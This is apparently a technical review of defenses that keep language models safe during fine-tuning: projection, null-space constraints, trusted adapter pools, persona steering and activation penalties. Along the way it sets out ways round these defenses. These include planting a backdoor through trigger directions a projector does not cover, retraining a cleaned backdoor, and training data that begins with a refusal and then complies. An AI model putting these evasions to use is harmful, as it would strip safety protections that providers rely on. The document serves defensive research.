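Their projection divides VVᵀ by the square of V's largest singular value, whereas Safe LoRA's faster form divides it by ‖V‖. The two versions differ only in overall scale, and theirs leaves the strongest direction at full size while reducing the others. The table shows refusal rates when they projected every matrix. Its ranges cover three runs per attack, or two for adaptive attacker B. The clean model refused 92% to 96% of the requests.

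| Treatment | Norm left | Ordinary attack, all seven matrices | Ordinary attack, attention only | Adaptive attacker A | Adaptive attacker B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–6% |
| Alignment projection | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Equal shrinking | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% | 94–96% |

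Against the adaptive attackers, shrinking the update worked as well as projecting it. For attacker A, both treatments reduced the update to 8% of its original norm. Both treatments returned refusal to the clean model's level, so shrinking alone was enough, but this comparison can't rule out an added benefit from the direction of the projection. The adaptive updates were also small before treatment, with norms a little over a third of that in the first ordinary attack.

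Projection worked clearly better than shrinking the update against the ordinary attacks. At the midpoint of each range, shrinking restored 63% refusal in the first attack and projection restored 92%. In the second, they restored 49% and 87%. Shrinking the update therefore reproduces roughly 55% to 70% of projection's benefit, and the rest comes from changing the update's direction.

That remainder is not evidence that the alignment directions are special, because projecting onto random directions should also reduce harm more than shrinking the whole update to the same norm. A projection that keeps a random quarter of the directions keeps, on average, a quarter of the update's squared norm, and so half its norm, but only a quarter of its effect on harm. Shrinking the update to half its norm keeps half of that effect. At 12% of the norm, shrinking would leave 12% of the effect and a random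 projection only 1.4%. These figures are this report's own estimates and assume that harm changes linearly with the weights. Lee and colleagues' projection scales directions by different amounts instead of keeping or dropping them, so it would fall somewhere between uniform shrinking and a random projection.

The random-subspace results fit this estimate. Those projections kept 42% to 46% of the norm, which implies that they kept 18% to 21% of the push, somewhat more than the 8% to 17% that shrinking left. They also restored less refusal against both ordinary attacks. But they can't serve as an equal-size control for the alignment projection, because they kept much more of the norm than it did.

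No experiment has yet shown that any of Safe LoRA's benefit comes from the alignment directions. A direct test would keep the alignment projection's scaling factors but assign them to random directions, then compare the two projections on refusal and on performance in a useful task. Task performance matters because a projection that leaves 8% to 17% of an update's norm in every matrix may erase most of what the customer wanted the model to learn. A milder threshold in the same experiment left 28% to 79% of the norm, but refusal after the ordinary attacks stayed between 0% and 4%.

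## Can null-space constraints keep safety intact during fine-tuning?

Safe LoRA and similar methods try to identify which weight changes are safe. A null-space constraint instead allows any change to a weight matrix that preserves the matrix's outputs on a chosen set of harmful prompts. If the aligned model refused those prompts, it should keep refusing them whatever the customer's data contain, and the defender doesn't need to know what a harmful update looks like.

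### From activations to a projector

The defender runs the aligned model on harmful prompts and records the activations that enter one weight matrix W. These activations become the columns of a matrix K, which has d rows and one column per token. Fine-tuning changes the outputs for those tokens by ΔW·K, so the outputs stay the same if

ΔW·K = 0

K can have a very large number of columns, but KKᵀ is always d by d and has the same unused directions. For any direction q of length 1,

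qᵀ(KKᵀ)q = ‖Kᵀq‖²

The right-hand side adds up the squared components of all the stored activations along q, so it is zero only if no activation uses q at all. The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are d perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each one equals this sum. The defender keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix Q, forms the projector

P = QQᵀ

and replaces every update ΔW with ΔWP.

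P is on the right, so it restricts which inputs the update can respond to but not the update's output. SaLoRA's projector is on the left, so it restricts the output for every prompt.

Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice. An attention matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts of eight tokens each would already supply 4,160 activations, enough to use every direction at least slightly. The defender therefore has to choose a cutoff τ and treat any eigenvalue below it as zero. The protection then leaks, but by a bounded amount:

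‖ΔWPK‖² ≤ τ·‖ΔWP‖²

The total squared change in the outputs, over all the stored tokens, is at most the cutoff times the energy of the projected update.

### One protected prompt in three dimensions

Suppose a matrix has three inputs and one output, and the only protected prompt produces the activation k = (1, 1, 0). Then KKᵀ has rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and its eigenvalues are 2, 0 and 0. The unused directions, with eigenvalue 0, are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Once scaled to length 1, they give a projector with rows (0.5, −0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

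If the proposed update is the row (3, 1, 2), it would change the output for the protected prompt by 3 + 1 = 4. Multiplying the update by P gives (1, −1, 2), which changes that output by 1 − 1 = 0.

A new harmful prompt might have the activation a = (1, 1, 1), which lies partly outside the protected direction. The original update would change its output by 6, and the projected one changes it by 2. Further training can undo this partial protection. For example, the update (1, −1, 6) changes the new prompt's output by the full 6 and still leaves the protected prompt's output unchanged.

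The earlier formula for blocked subspaces gives the length of this detour. Two-thirds of a's squared length lies along the protected direction, so the shortest update that produces a given change on a becomes 1/√(1 − 2/3), or about 1.7, times as long. For the update to become ten times as long, 99% of a's squared length would have to lie in protected directions. The same formula applies to a customer's harmless task, which becomes harder to learn if its activations lie mostly in protected directions. Before any training, a provider can measure the share of squared length in protected directions for both harmful and customer activations, using harmful prompts left out of K and a sample of the customer's data.

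A lower cutoff protects refusal better but leaves less room for learning. Suppose we add a second protected prompt with the activation (1, 1, 0.1). The eigenvalues are now about 4, 0.005 and 0, and the direction for 0.005 is very close to the third input. With a cutoff of 0.001, only (1, −1, 0) remains free, so the layer can learn almost nothing from the third input. With a cutoff of 0.01, the third input stays available, but an update of length 10 along the 0.005 direction shifts the protected outputs by about 0.7 in total.

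### Why every trained layer needs protection

The guarantee for one matrix assumes that its inputs have not changed. A protected prompt reaches the second layer with its original activations only if the first layer's outputs are unchanged, and the same holds for every later layer. If each trained matrix has its own projector, the guarantee extends to the whole network. Frozen matrices need no projector, but a single trained matrix without one changes the inputs of later layers from k to k + δ, and their projectors were not built to cover δ. Small errors from a loose cutoff also pass to later layers in this way.

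*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of projector to the output matrix of each layer's feed-forward block and pairs it with a constraint on activations. On its own, the projector preserves the matrix's outputs on the stored prompts only as long as the matrix's inputs don't change.

If K contains only activations from harmful prompts, an exact constraint guarantees only that the model's choice of the first token of its answer is preserved, because each later token brings activations that K may not contain. This may be enough when the first few words determine whether the model refuses, but a defender could extend the protection by also recording activations on the model's own refusals.

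### How GuardSpace combines a projector with a safe starting point

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GuardSpace, a method built around this projector. An expanded version appeared at ICLR in 2026. GuardSpace has two parts.

The first part sets the starting point for LoRA training. GuardSpace applies SVD to WC, where C = KKᵀ. Multiplying by C emphasizes what W does on harmful prompts. The components with the largest singular values matter most for the model's response to those prompts, so GuardSpace freezes them. It takes the 128 components with the smallest singular values, multiplies them by C⁻¹ to undo the multiplication by C, and uses them as the starting values of A and B.

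The second part is the projector, which turns the trainable update into BAP throughout training. GuardSpace also subtracts the initial value of BAP from the frozen weights, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. The paper describes keeping only eigenvectors with eigenvalues of zero. Several hundred prompts would normally leave no eigenvalues at exactly zero, so the method presumably counts those within some numerical tolerance as zero.

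Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. To measure harmfulness, they gave the models unseen malicious prompts and calculated the share of answers that a classifier flagged as unsafe. The first version of the paper tests Llama 2, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and the conference version adds Mistral and Llama 3.1. The table gives the conference version's results after training on math problems.

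| Model | Unsafe answers: original | LoRA | GuardSpace | Math accuracy: original | LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.4% | 56.0% | 3.6% | 13.0% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.8% | 30.0% | 3.2% | 49.0% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0% | 50.0% | 2.8% | 77.2% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 60.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% | 40.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.6% | 74.0% | 12.0% | 57.4% | 66.4% | 73.8% |

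GuardSpace kept every model within about 2.4 percentage points of its original harmfulness, and four of the five learned the task. The exception was Gemma, which got worse at math with either method. This is stronger evidence than most of the results for Safe LoRA, because a method that worked only by shrinking the update would have lost the math gains too. In the same tests, Safe LoRA left Llama 2 with 36.0% unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA, but left it out because it did consistently worse than all the defenses they report.

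The accuracy comparison with LoRA is not entirely fair because GuardSpace's adapters had more capacity. They started from 128 components of each matrix, while the LoRA baseline had rank 8.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of harmful data in Llama 2's fine-tuning set. As that share rose from zero to 20%, the rate of unsafe answers after ordinary LoRA training rose from 8.8% to 60.0%, though not steadily. With GuardSpace, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%, and math accuracy stayed between 22.4% and 28.6%. The tests stopped at 20% harmful data, but a provider could face a dataset that is entirely harmful.

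### Which part of GuardSpace does the work?

The conference version tests the two parts separately on two models and two tasks. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Starting point only | Projector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, math | 56.0% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2, news topics | 17.6% | 58.8% | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral, math | 60.0% | 61.6% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
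| Mistral, news topics | 54.8% | 57.6% | 16.4% | 11.6% |

Nearly all of the protection comes from the projector. Without the projector, initializing A and B from safety-irrelevant pieces did little or nothing, and on news topics it left Llama 2 far more harmful than ordinary LoRA did. Training can move A and B away from their starting values, so this initialization does not keep the update in safe directions.

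The researchers also tested a random projector, a control that many of the projection studies lack. Attack success stayed close to 100% in every epoch. With no projector, it stayed low for several epochs and passed 20% only after about the seventh. So restricting training is not enough by itself to make a projector help. But it is odd that the random projector did much worse than no projector from the start, since a random restriction should slow harmful learning if it has any effect. The random projector may have damaged the model in some other way, for example if the frozen weights no longer canceled the adapter's starting values. A cleaner control would match the rank of P and confirm that the model still refuses harmful requests before training begins.

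It is also unclear whether the protected prompts need to be harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest activation directions for harmful and harmless prompts span much the same subspace, so a projector built from harmful prompts may limit changes on most text. Consistent with this, the conference version reports that after training on movie-review sentiment, Llama 2 scored 45.8% on a broad knowledge test with GuardSpace and 42.5% with ordinary LoRA, compared with 46.1% before training. The projector evidently preserved more than refusal. Building P from harmless prompts and measuring refusal after fine-tuning would show how much of the protection is specific to safety. If that version worked as well, GuardSpace would still be useful, but its success would not be evidence for a harmful subspace.

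### Unfamiliar prompts and informed attackers

A few hundred prompts in K seem to be enough to keep the model's answers safe on many other prompts. After training on math, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 24.8% of the time with 120 prompts in K, 4.4% with 220, and 3.6% with 520. Accuracy barely changed. The test prompts came from a different dataset than the prompts in K, and drawing K from several different harmful datasets in turn made only a modest difference.

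The conference version includes a harder test, which builds P from 520 toxic prompts about gender, race, nationality and religion, then tests the model on 340 prompts about disability. After fine-tuning with GuardSpace, two of the 340 answers (0.59%) were unsafe, the same as before fine-tuning, compared with 34.4% after ordinary LoRA. The prompts differ in topic, but they come from one dataset and target people in similar ways, so their activations may overlap heavily. On another benchmark of harmful requests, GuardSpace gave 18.8% unsafe answers, compared with 15.2% for the original model and 12.7% for AsFT, a defense that penalizes the part of an update outside the alignment delta's direction.

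None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the projector. In a fine-tuning service, such an attacker can't remove P but can choose training data that P doesn't cover. In the three-dimensional example, let (1, 1, 0) be a harmful request and let a trigger phrase add (0, 0, 1) to it. An update of (1, −1, 6) has no effect on the plain request but a large effect on the request with the trigger, which makes it a backdoor. The provider would have to guess the trigger to find the backdoor with ordinary safety tests, and K would need activations that contain the trigger's direction to block it. An unusual language or encoding could also serve as the trigger. This weakness is separate from the claim that curvature defeats null-space methods, since it exists even if every layer enforces its constraint exactly.

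Null-space projection is also unreliable for removing an existing backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that LoRA adapters cleaned by subspace projection went from 0% attack success back to 100% after one epoch of training on five examples. The loss in that epoch was 0.399, compared with 2.270 for a fresh adapter learning the same backdoor, so most of the backdoor must have survived the cleaning. Every other weight-based repair in the comparison failed just as quickly, including one that projects onto null spaces at both ends of the update. A provider that controls all later training could keep its constraint in place, but anyone who downloads the repaired adapter can retrain it without the constraint.

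### Protecting abilities while training for safety

The same algebra can protect a model's abilities during safety training. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded activations on 1,000 examples of general instructions, math and code, then confined safety training to directions those examples hardly use, with a cutoff of 0.0005. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a safety classifier to score its answers to about 11,000 prompts.

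The table compares the method (NSPO) with the original models and with DPO trained on the safety labels of the full dataset, which has about two and a half times as many examples as NSPO used. The first two score columns show the share of harmful requests that succeeded on each of two benchmarks.

| Model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Elementary math | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
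| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 5.7% | 14.8% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 18.3% | 40.9% | 80.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 71.7% |

The math test partly measures performance on familiar prompts, because the protected math examples came from the same dataset. But none of the protected examples came from the knowledge test, and scores there held up too.

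DPO and reinforcement learning differ in many ways, so the projector's effect is easier to judge by comparing reinforcement learning runs with each other. Without any constraint, the model became safe but lost general ability. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, it kept its abilities but gained much less safety. With the projector, it gained most of the safety and kept most of its general ability.

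Niu and colleagues also found that lower cutoffs preserved abilities better but weakened safety training, while higher cutoffs did the reverse. Using more examples had the same effect as lowering the cutoff. Each eigenvalue in the derivation is a sum over tokens, so doubling the data roughly doubles the eigenvalues and leaves fewer of them below a fixed cutoff. A cutoff that works for one set of prompts therefore can't simply be copied to another. GuardSpace instead protects safety while training on the customer's task, so a lower cutoff should favor safety and a higher one the task.

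*DNAlign* (2026) applies the reversed idea while the model is running. It projects a safety signal onto directions that neutral knowledge doesn't use, then adds the result to the model's internal state.

NSPO's success also suggests a way to attack models. Niu and colleagues prove that the projected gradient still improves the training objective for small enough steps, because the inner product of a gradient G with its projection GP equals ‖GP‖², which is never negative. The proof doesn't depend on the objective being safety. If a model can learn to refuse more through updates in directions that ordinary tasks hardly use, an attacker who controls training can probably use those directions to teach it to refuse less while keeping its abilities intact.

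### Allowing only what trusted adapters can express

Null-space constraints forbid a set of directions and leave the rest open. Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, does the opposite and permits only combinations of adapters that the provider already trusts. The starting point was 196 public LoRA adapters for flan-t5-large, a small instruction-following model. Fine-tuning can move only within the space these adapters span, by adjusting 128 numbers:

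update = average adapter + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₂₈d₁₂₈

The directions d come from the pool of adapters and stay fixed, so training changes only the numbers z. This resembles the random-subspace training used to measure intrinsic dimension, but with trusted directions instead of random ones. The method requires adapters for different tasks to share structure, as the universal weight subspace hypothesis predicts, but only across the tasks the provider wants to support.

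On clean classification data, the constrained model did as well as ordinary LoRA. Polly then inverted the labels in the training data. Ordinary LoRA learned the inversion, and its accuracy fell to between 3% and 26%. The constrained model still answered 62% to 96% correctly on tasks that the pool covered. It could not fit the inverted labels, and its training loss was about 120 times as high as on clean data.

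A loss that stays high could warn a provider about poisoned data, but a legitimate task unlike anything in the pool might trigger the same warning, and the provider would have to decide which it was. Polly reports that ordinary fine-tuning performs better on tasks the pool covers poorly, so a customer with an unusual task would get a worse model.

Polly also tested an attacker who knew the constraint and optimized a backdoor inside the permitted subspace. The attack succeeded 8% of the time on one task, where the target behavior was unlike anything in the pool, compared with 100% for ordinary LoRA. It succeeded 85% of the time on the other task, where the target matched a common behavior in the pool. Polly acknowledges that two tasks are too few to establish when the constraint works. The pattern makes sense, though, because the constraint permits whatever the pool's adapters already do,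 and combining trusted adapters can also produce behavior that none of them has alone.

Part of the protection may come from having so few adjustable parameters, rather than from the trusted directions themselves. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison with 128 random directions. If the pool matters, the random directions should fit clean data worse than the trusted ones.

The attacks on flan-t5-large were inverted labels and backdoors, so they don't show how well a trusted pool would protect refusal in a chat model. There is reason to expect it to do worse, because removing safety means making the model comply, and most instruction-tuned adapters already train it to follow instructions. In the Alpaca experiments, fine-tuning on harmless instructions was enough to weaken refusal. A pool of such adapters could therefore contain the direction an attacker wants even if every dataset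 behind it was clean. A provider would have to test each adapter's effect on refusal before adding it to the pool, then search for harmful combinations of the adapters that passed.

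## Is it better to constrain activations than weights?

GuardSpace and the other null-space methods restrict how the weights can change. A fine-tuning provider can instead restrict the activations that the weights produce. Many different weight changes can lead to the same activation, so one constraint on activations can block all of them.

Suppose a model behaves harmfully when the first coordinate of a layer's output is large. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the input (1, 0) gives the output (1, 0). A weight filter could block any change to this matrix that affects the first coordinate of the output. Training could still change an earlier layer so that the input becomes (1, 3), and the unchanged matrix would then output (4, 3). If the provider instead sets the first coordinate of the output to zero, it stays at zero however the weights before it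 change.

The layers after the constraint remain a weak point. They now receive (0, 3), and fine-tuning could train a later matrix to turn that back into (3, 0).

Real models can also regain a behavior without reversing much of the weight edit that changed it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models whose weights were edited to steer their behavior in a chosen direction. Later fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even where the original behavior had largely returned.

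### Removing the persona subspace during training

Nadaf tested both kinds of constraint on emergent misalignment, using persona directions found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. While the model trained on risky financial advice, Nadaf replaced every activation h at layers 18, 24 and 30 with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are up to four persona directions for that layer. This also stops gradients from flowing back along those directions. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without the subspace.

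The weight version removed the same directions from the gradient of the LoRA factor B. "Adherence" in the table is the share of answers to financial questions that contain the bad advice the model was trained to give.

| Training | Broad misalignment | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, seven types of matrix | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 0.894 |
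| Ordinary, two types of matrix | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradient | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Only the persona part of the weight gradient kept | 11.5% | 0.507 |

The activation result held up after a second epoch, when misalignment was 0.02% compared with 25.3% for ordinary training, and when the training data was advice about extreme sports (0.0% compared with 25.9%). The random control is weaker than it looks, though, because ordinary activations lie much more along the persona directions than along random ones. Removing the persona subspace therefore disturbs the model more than removing a random one. Nadaf did not test a random subspace that the model uses equally heavily.

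The last row shows that weight updates along the persona directions can cause some of the harm. The row above it shows that training can cause harm without them. A likely reason, as in the toy example, is that the original matrices could still write along the persona directions when their inputs changed, even though the filter stopped the updates from doing so.

The activation runs trained seven types of matrix in each layer, while the weight runs trained only the two that write to the residual stream, so each result is best compared with its own ordinary run. The weight filter also pooled the directions from all three layers into one subspace of up to 12 dimensions.

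### What else does the projection remove?

Nadaf had required adherence to stay within five percentage points of the ordinary run, but under the activation projection it fell to zero. A provider may not mind that a model failed to learn to give bad financial advice. It would matter more if the model had lost the ability to portray bad characters, for example in fiction, and Nadaf did not test this for the activation projection. A harmless fine-tune kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same projection, but this is little reassurance because adherence comes from the same alignment ratings as misalignment. Anything that raises those ratings gives a harmless fine-tune a high adherence score and a harmful one a low score.

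Alternatively, the model may have learned the bad advice, but in a form that works only while the subspace is removed. Turning the projection off would then hide the behavior. Testing the trained model with the projection on would settle this.

Similar methods have had smaller drawbacks. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes one called concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. This method also projects directions out of the activations during training but not afterward. It cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. Nadaf notes that finding the directions requires a model that fine-tuning has already misaligned.

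Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, removing one persona direction from a band of late layers during LoRA training on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the random control, and they conclude that it kept the narrow skill of writing such code. However, ordinary training on the same data gave a rate of about 28%, so if both rates were measured the same way, removing either direction prevented the model from learning most of that skill.

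### Editing the weights afterward

A provider might prefer to train normally and remove the persona directions from the finished model. Nadaf tried three ways of doing this, and all failed. In the most informative attempt, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the outputs of matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona direction back to the activations in increasing amounts, reasoning that a model without the disposition should need more of it to become misaligned.

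The edited model began to favor misaligned answers at the same dose as the unedited one, and its response to higher doses was about 21% steeper. When Nadaf re-extracted the persona subspace from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the space the edit should have cleared.

All three edits used directions from activations, which account for very little of the weight update. Nadaf also trained a model while blocking the core shared by the three misaligned models' weight updates. This lowered the model's relative preference for misaligned answers by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. Nadaf has not tried removing this core from a model that has already been trained.

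### Adding the unwanted direction on purpose

Chen and colleagues proposed a stranger intervention in 2025, called preventive steering. They push the model toward the unwanted trait while it trains, then stop pushing when training ends. The push is a persona vector e, which is the model's average activation on answers written under a prompt that asks for the trait, minus its average on answers written under the opposite prompt. At one layer, training uses

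h + α·e

in place of h, where α sets the strength.

A toy loss shows why this can work. Let x be the model's own activation along the persona direction, starting at 0, and suppose the harmful data fit best when the total is 5. With a push of size α, the loss is

½(x + α − 5)²

and training moves x to 5 − α. Without a push, x rises to 5. With a push of 5, the data already fit and x stays at 0. A push of 8 drives x down to −3, so the finished model has less of the trait than it started with. A push of −4, away from the trait, drives x up to 9.

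Projection instead sets the persona component to zero whatever x is, so x receives no gradient and training has to fit the data in some other way.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, checked this explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. The gradient pushed activations toward the "evil" persona vector without steering and away from it with steering. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained model scored 33 for malice with steering and 92 without. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice in place.

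Steering also lowered malice in an already malicious model, by 61 points relative to further training without steering. This resembles the toy model, where a push of 8 drives x below zero. But steering still gave some protection when Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the persona vector, so the toy model explains only part of the effect.

Stronger steering also blocks harmless learning. Grant and colleagues put all the malicious answers in capital letters to see whether the model could learn the format without the malice. At the strength that gave a malice score in the thirties, only 51% of the model's text was in capitals, compared with 99% without steering. Higher strengths removed nearly all the malice but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

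### When steering away backfires

The toy loss predicts that pushing the model away from a trait during training will make the trait stronger afterward. Drake and Eberstadt found this effect in models they fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on unrelated questions, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
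|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The random figure for the smaller model is a range across the three runs.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the outcome depends on the training data. On their account, the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code, so removing it helps. With openly harmful medical advice, the persona is part of a broader solution, and training compensates for pushing against it.

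The choice of operation seems a better explanation. The optimizer can cancel a fixed push, but projection removes whatever the optimizer adds along the direction. Nadaf's training data was openly harmful too, and projection still prevented the misalignment. Nadaf also reports that Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment at two other model sizes by using projection during training, with a different fine-tuning method.

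### Side effects on refusal

A persona vector can affect behavior other than its own trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo et al., 2026) fine-tuned three chat models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, while steering toward the same trait. As steering increased, coherence held steady and scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most about two points, but refusal changed far more.

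In Qwen2.5 7B, steering toward hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the model still scored 77.3% for hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 61.0% to 22.0%, and the hallucination score was still 94.6%. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, so steering may mainly have prevented that.

Steering toward sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In Qwen2.5 14B, harmful compliance fell slightly on one benchmark, but compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be noise. The large changes show that a persona vector can affect behavior well beyond its trait.

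### Comparing the defenses on one model

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defenses that a fine-tuning provider could use:

- A KL penalty discourages changes in the model's output probabilities on the training data.
- LDIFS discourages changes in activations, measured by squared distance at every fifth layer.
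- Preventive steering adds an "evil" persona vector.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, then drops the instruction.
- Interleaving mixes in harmless examples equal to 5% of the training data. A refined version selects examples that misaligned models find much harder to predict than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The first two score columns average the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The algebra column averages the results for three versions of a harmless task in which the arithmetic symbols swap meanings. The last column shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on math problems, up from 66.3% before training.

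| Defense | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Swapped algebra | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 34.0% | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
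| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 35.7% | Not reported |

Preventive steering reduced misalignment the most and did not harm the algebra task, but it kept reinforcement learning from working. Even at a fifth of the strength, accuracy after training was 66.0%, no better than before. This is plausibly because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the evil vector makes those answers worse, whereas the answers in supervised training are fixed in advance.

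The KL penalty had the opposite weakness, allowing most of the reinforcement learning but keeping the model from learning the swapped symbols. It still let the model learn some unfamiliar material. On questions in Faroese, which the model initially could not handle, accuracy reached 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

Kaczér and colleagues prefer mixing selected examples into the fine-tuning data, which constrains neither weights nor activations. In their results for a 32-billion-parameter model, the main advantage of this method is that it removes most of the broad misalignment while preserving most of the narrow behavior. After training on bad medical advice, the undefended model gave misaligned answers to 35.4% of general questions and 64.3% of medical ones. Selected examples lowered these rates to 7.9% and 59.2%. Preventive steering lowered them to 0.4% and 3.2%, so it also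 blocked the narrow behavior, as Nadaf's projection had. Except for the reinforcement learning results, the reported scores come from single runs.

LDIFS constrains activations and didn't help. Its penalty also barely affected how well the model learned the harmful task, so it may have been too weak. But stricter limits also failed when Lu and colleagues tested them. When they trained a model on harmful examples while restricting how far its activations could drift, the share of harmful responses rose from 12% to 59%, though the amount of drift barely changed. Limiting how far the weights could move also failed, and the share rose from 8% to 73%. Limiting the total amount of change evidently still allows the specific changes that make a model harmful.

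### Holding the final hidden state in place

More selective constraints can also fail. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discourages fine-tuning from strengthening a fixed set of internal features that control misalignment. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting the target task, but the misalignment returned under prolonged training. The evidence is consistent with the misalignment shifting to other features or layers as training continued.

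Safety Bottleneck Regularization, the defense that Lu and colleagues propose, closes off later layers by acting where none remain. A language model scores each possible next token t by comparing its final hidden state h with a fixed vector for that token:

score(t) = h·wₜ

If h stays where it was, so do all the scores, whatever has happened to the weights before it.

Before fine-tuning, the provider records the final hidden state at the end of a few harmful requests, called anchors. During training, it adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

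λ × average of ‖h − h_original‖² over the anchors

The main experiments used eight anchors and λ = 50. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20 epochs on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of each dataset. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to unseen malicious requests that a classifier judged harmful.

| Defense | Average harmful score | Average task performance |
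|---|---|---|
| None | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| DeepAlign, which constrains output probabilities | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| Lisa, which limits distance from the original weights | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | 5.68 | 78.17 |

The protection also lasted through a 50-epoch run. On one task, the harmful score was only 7.3 even when harmful examples made up 30% of the data.

The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer where it was applied. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9 at layer 30, but 5.8 at layer 32, the last one. Even two unconstrained layers were apparently enough to rebuild most of the harmful behavior. This makes Nadaf's result more surprising, because that projection stopped at layer 30 of 48 and left the later layers unconstrained. Perhaps later layers can easily relearn how to comply with a request but not how to adopt a persona, or the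 difference may come from using a hard projection instead of a penalty.

### Queries unlike the anchors

The penalty constrains the hidden states of only a few anchor prompts, so protection for any other request depends on how similarly the model represents it to an anchor. A single randomly chosen anchor lowered the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6, which suggests that many harmful requests share much of their final representation. Lu and colleagues found that the average squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5 for unseen malicious requests and 6.8 for benign ones. After taking square roots, the malicious requests were about 60% as far from the anchor as the benign ones, so the two groups are less separate than the squared distances suggest.

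The anchors, the harmful training examples and the test requests were separate samples from the same dataset. A request written in code, in a rare language or as an ordinary programming task could lie much closer to the benign group. The best evidence that protection extends further is a backdoor test in which prompts containing a trigger produced a harmful score of 65.7 without any defense and 4.7 with the penalty. A provider could check other kinds of request by measuring their distance from the anchors, and add anchors where the distance is large. Eight anchors increased training time by 7%, but sets of 16 or more increased it by 18% to 39%.

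Like a null-space constraint built only from prompts, the penalty directly protects only the first token of the answer. An attacker could supply training examples that begin with a refusal and then comply, and the penalty would do little to stop the model from learning them. The method also can't preserve refusals beyond those the original model already gives.

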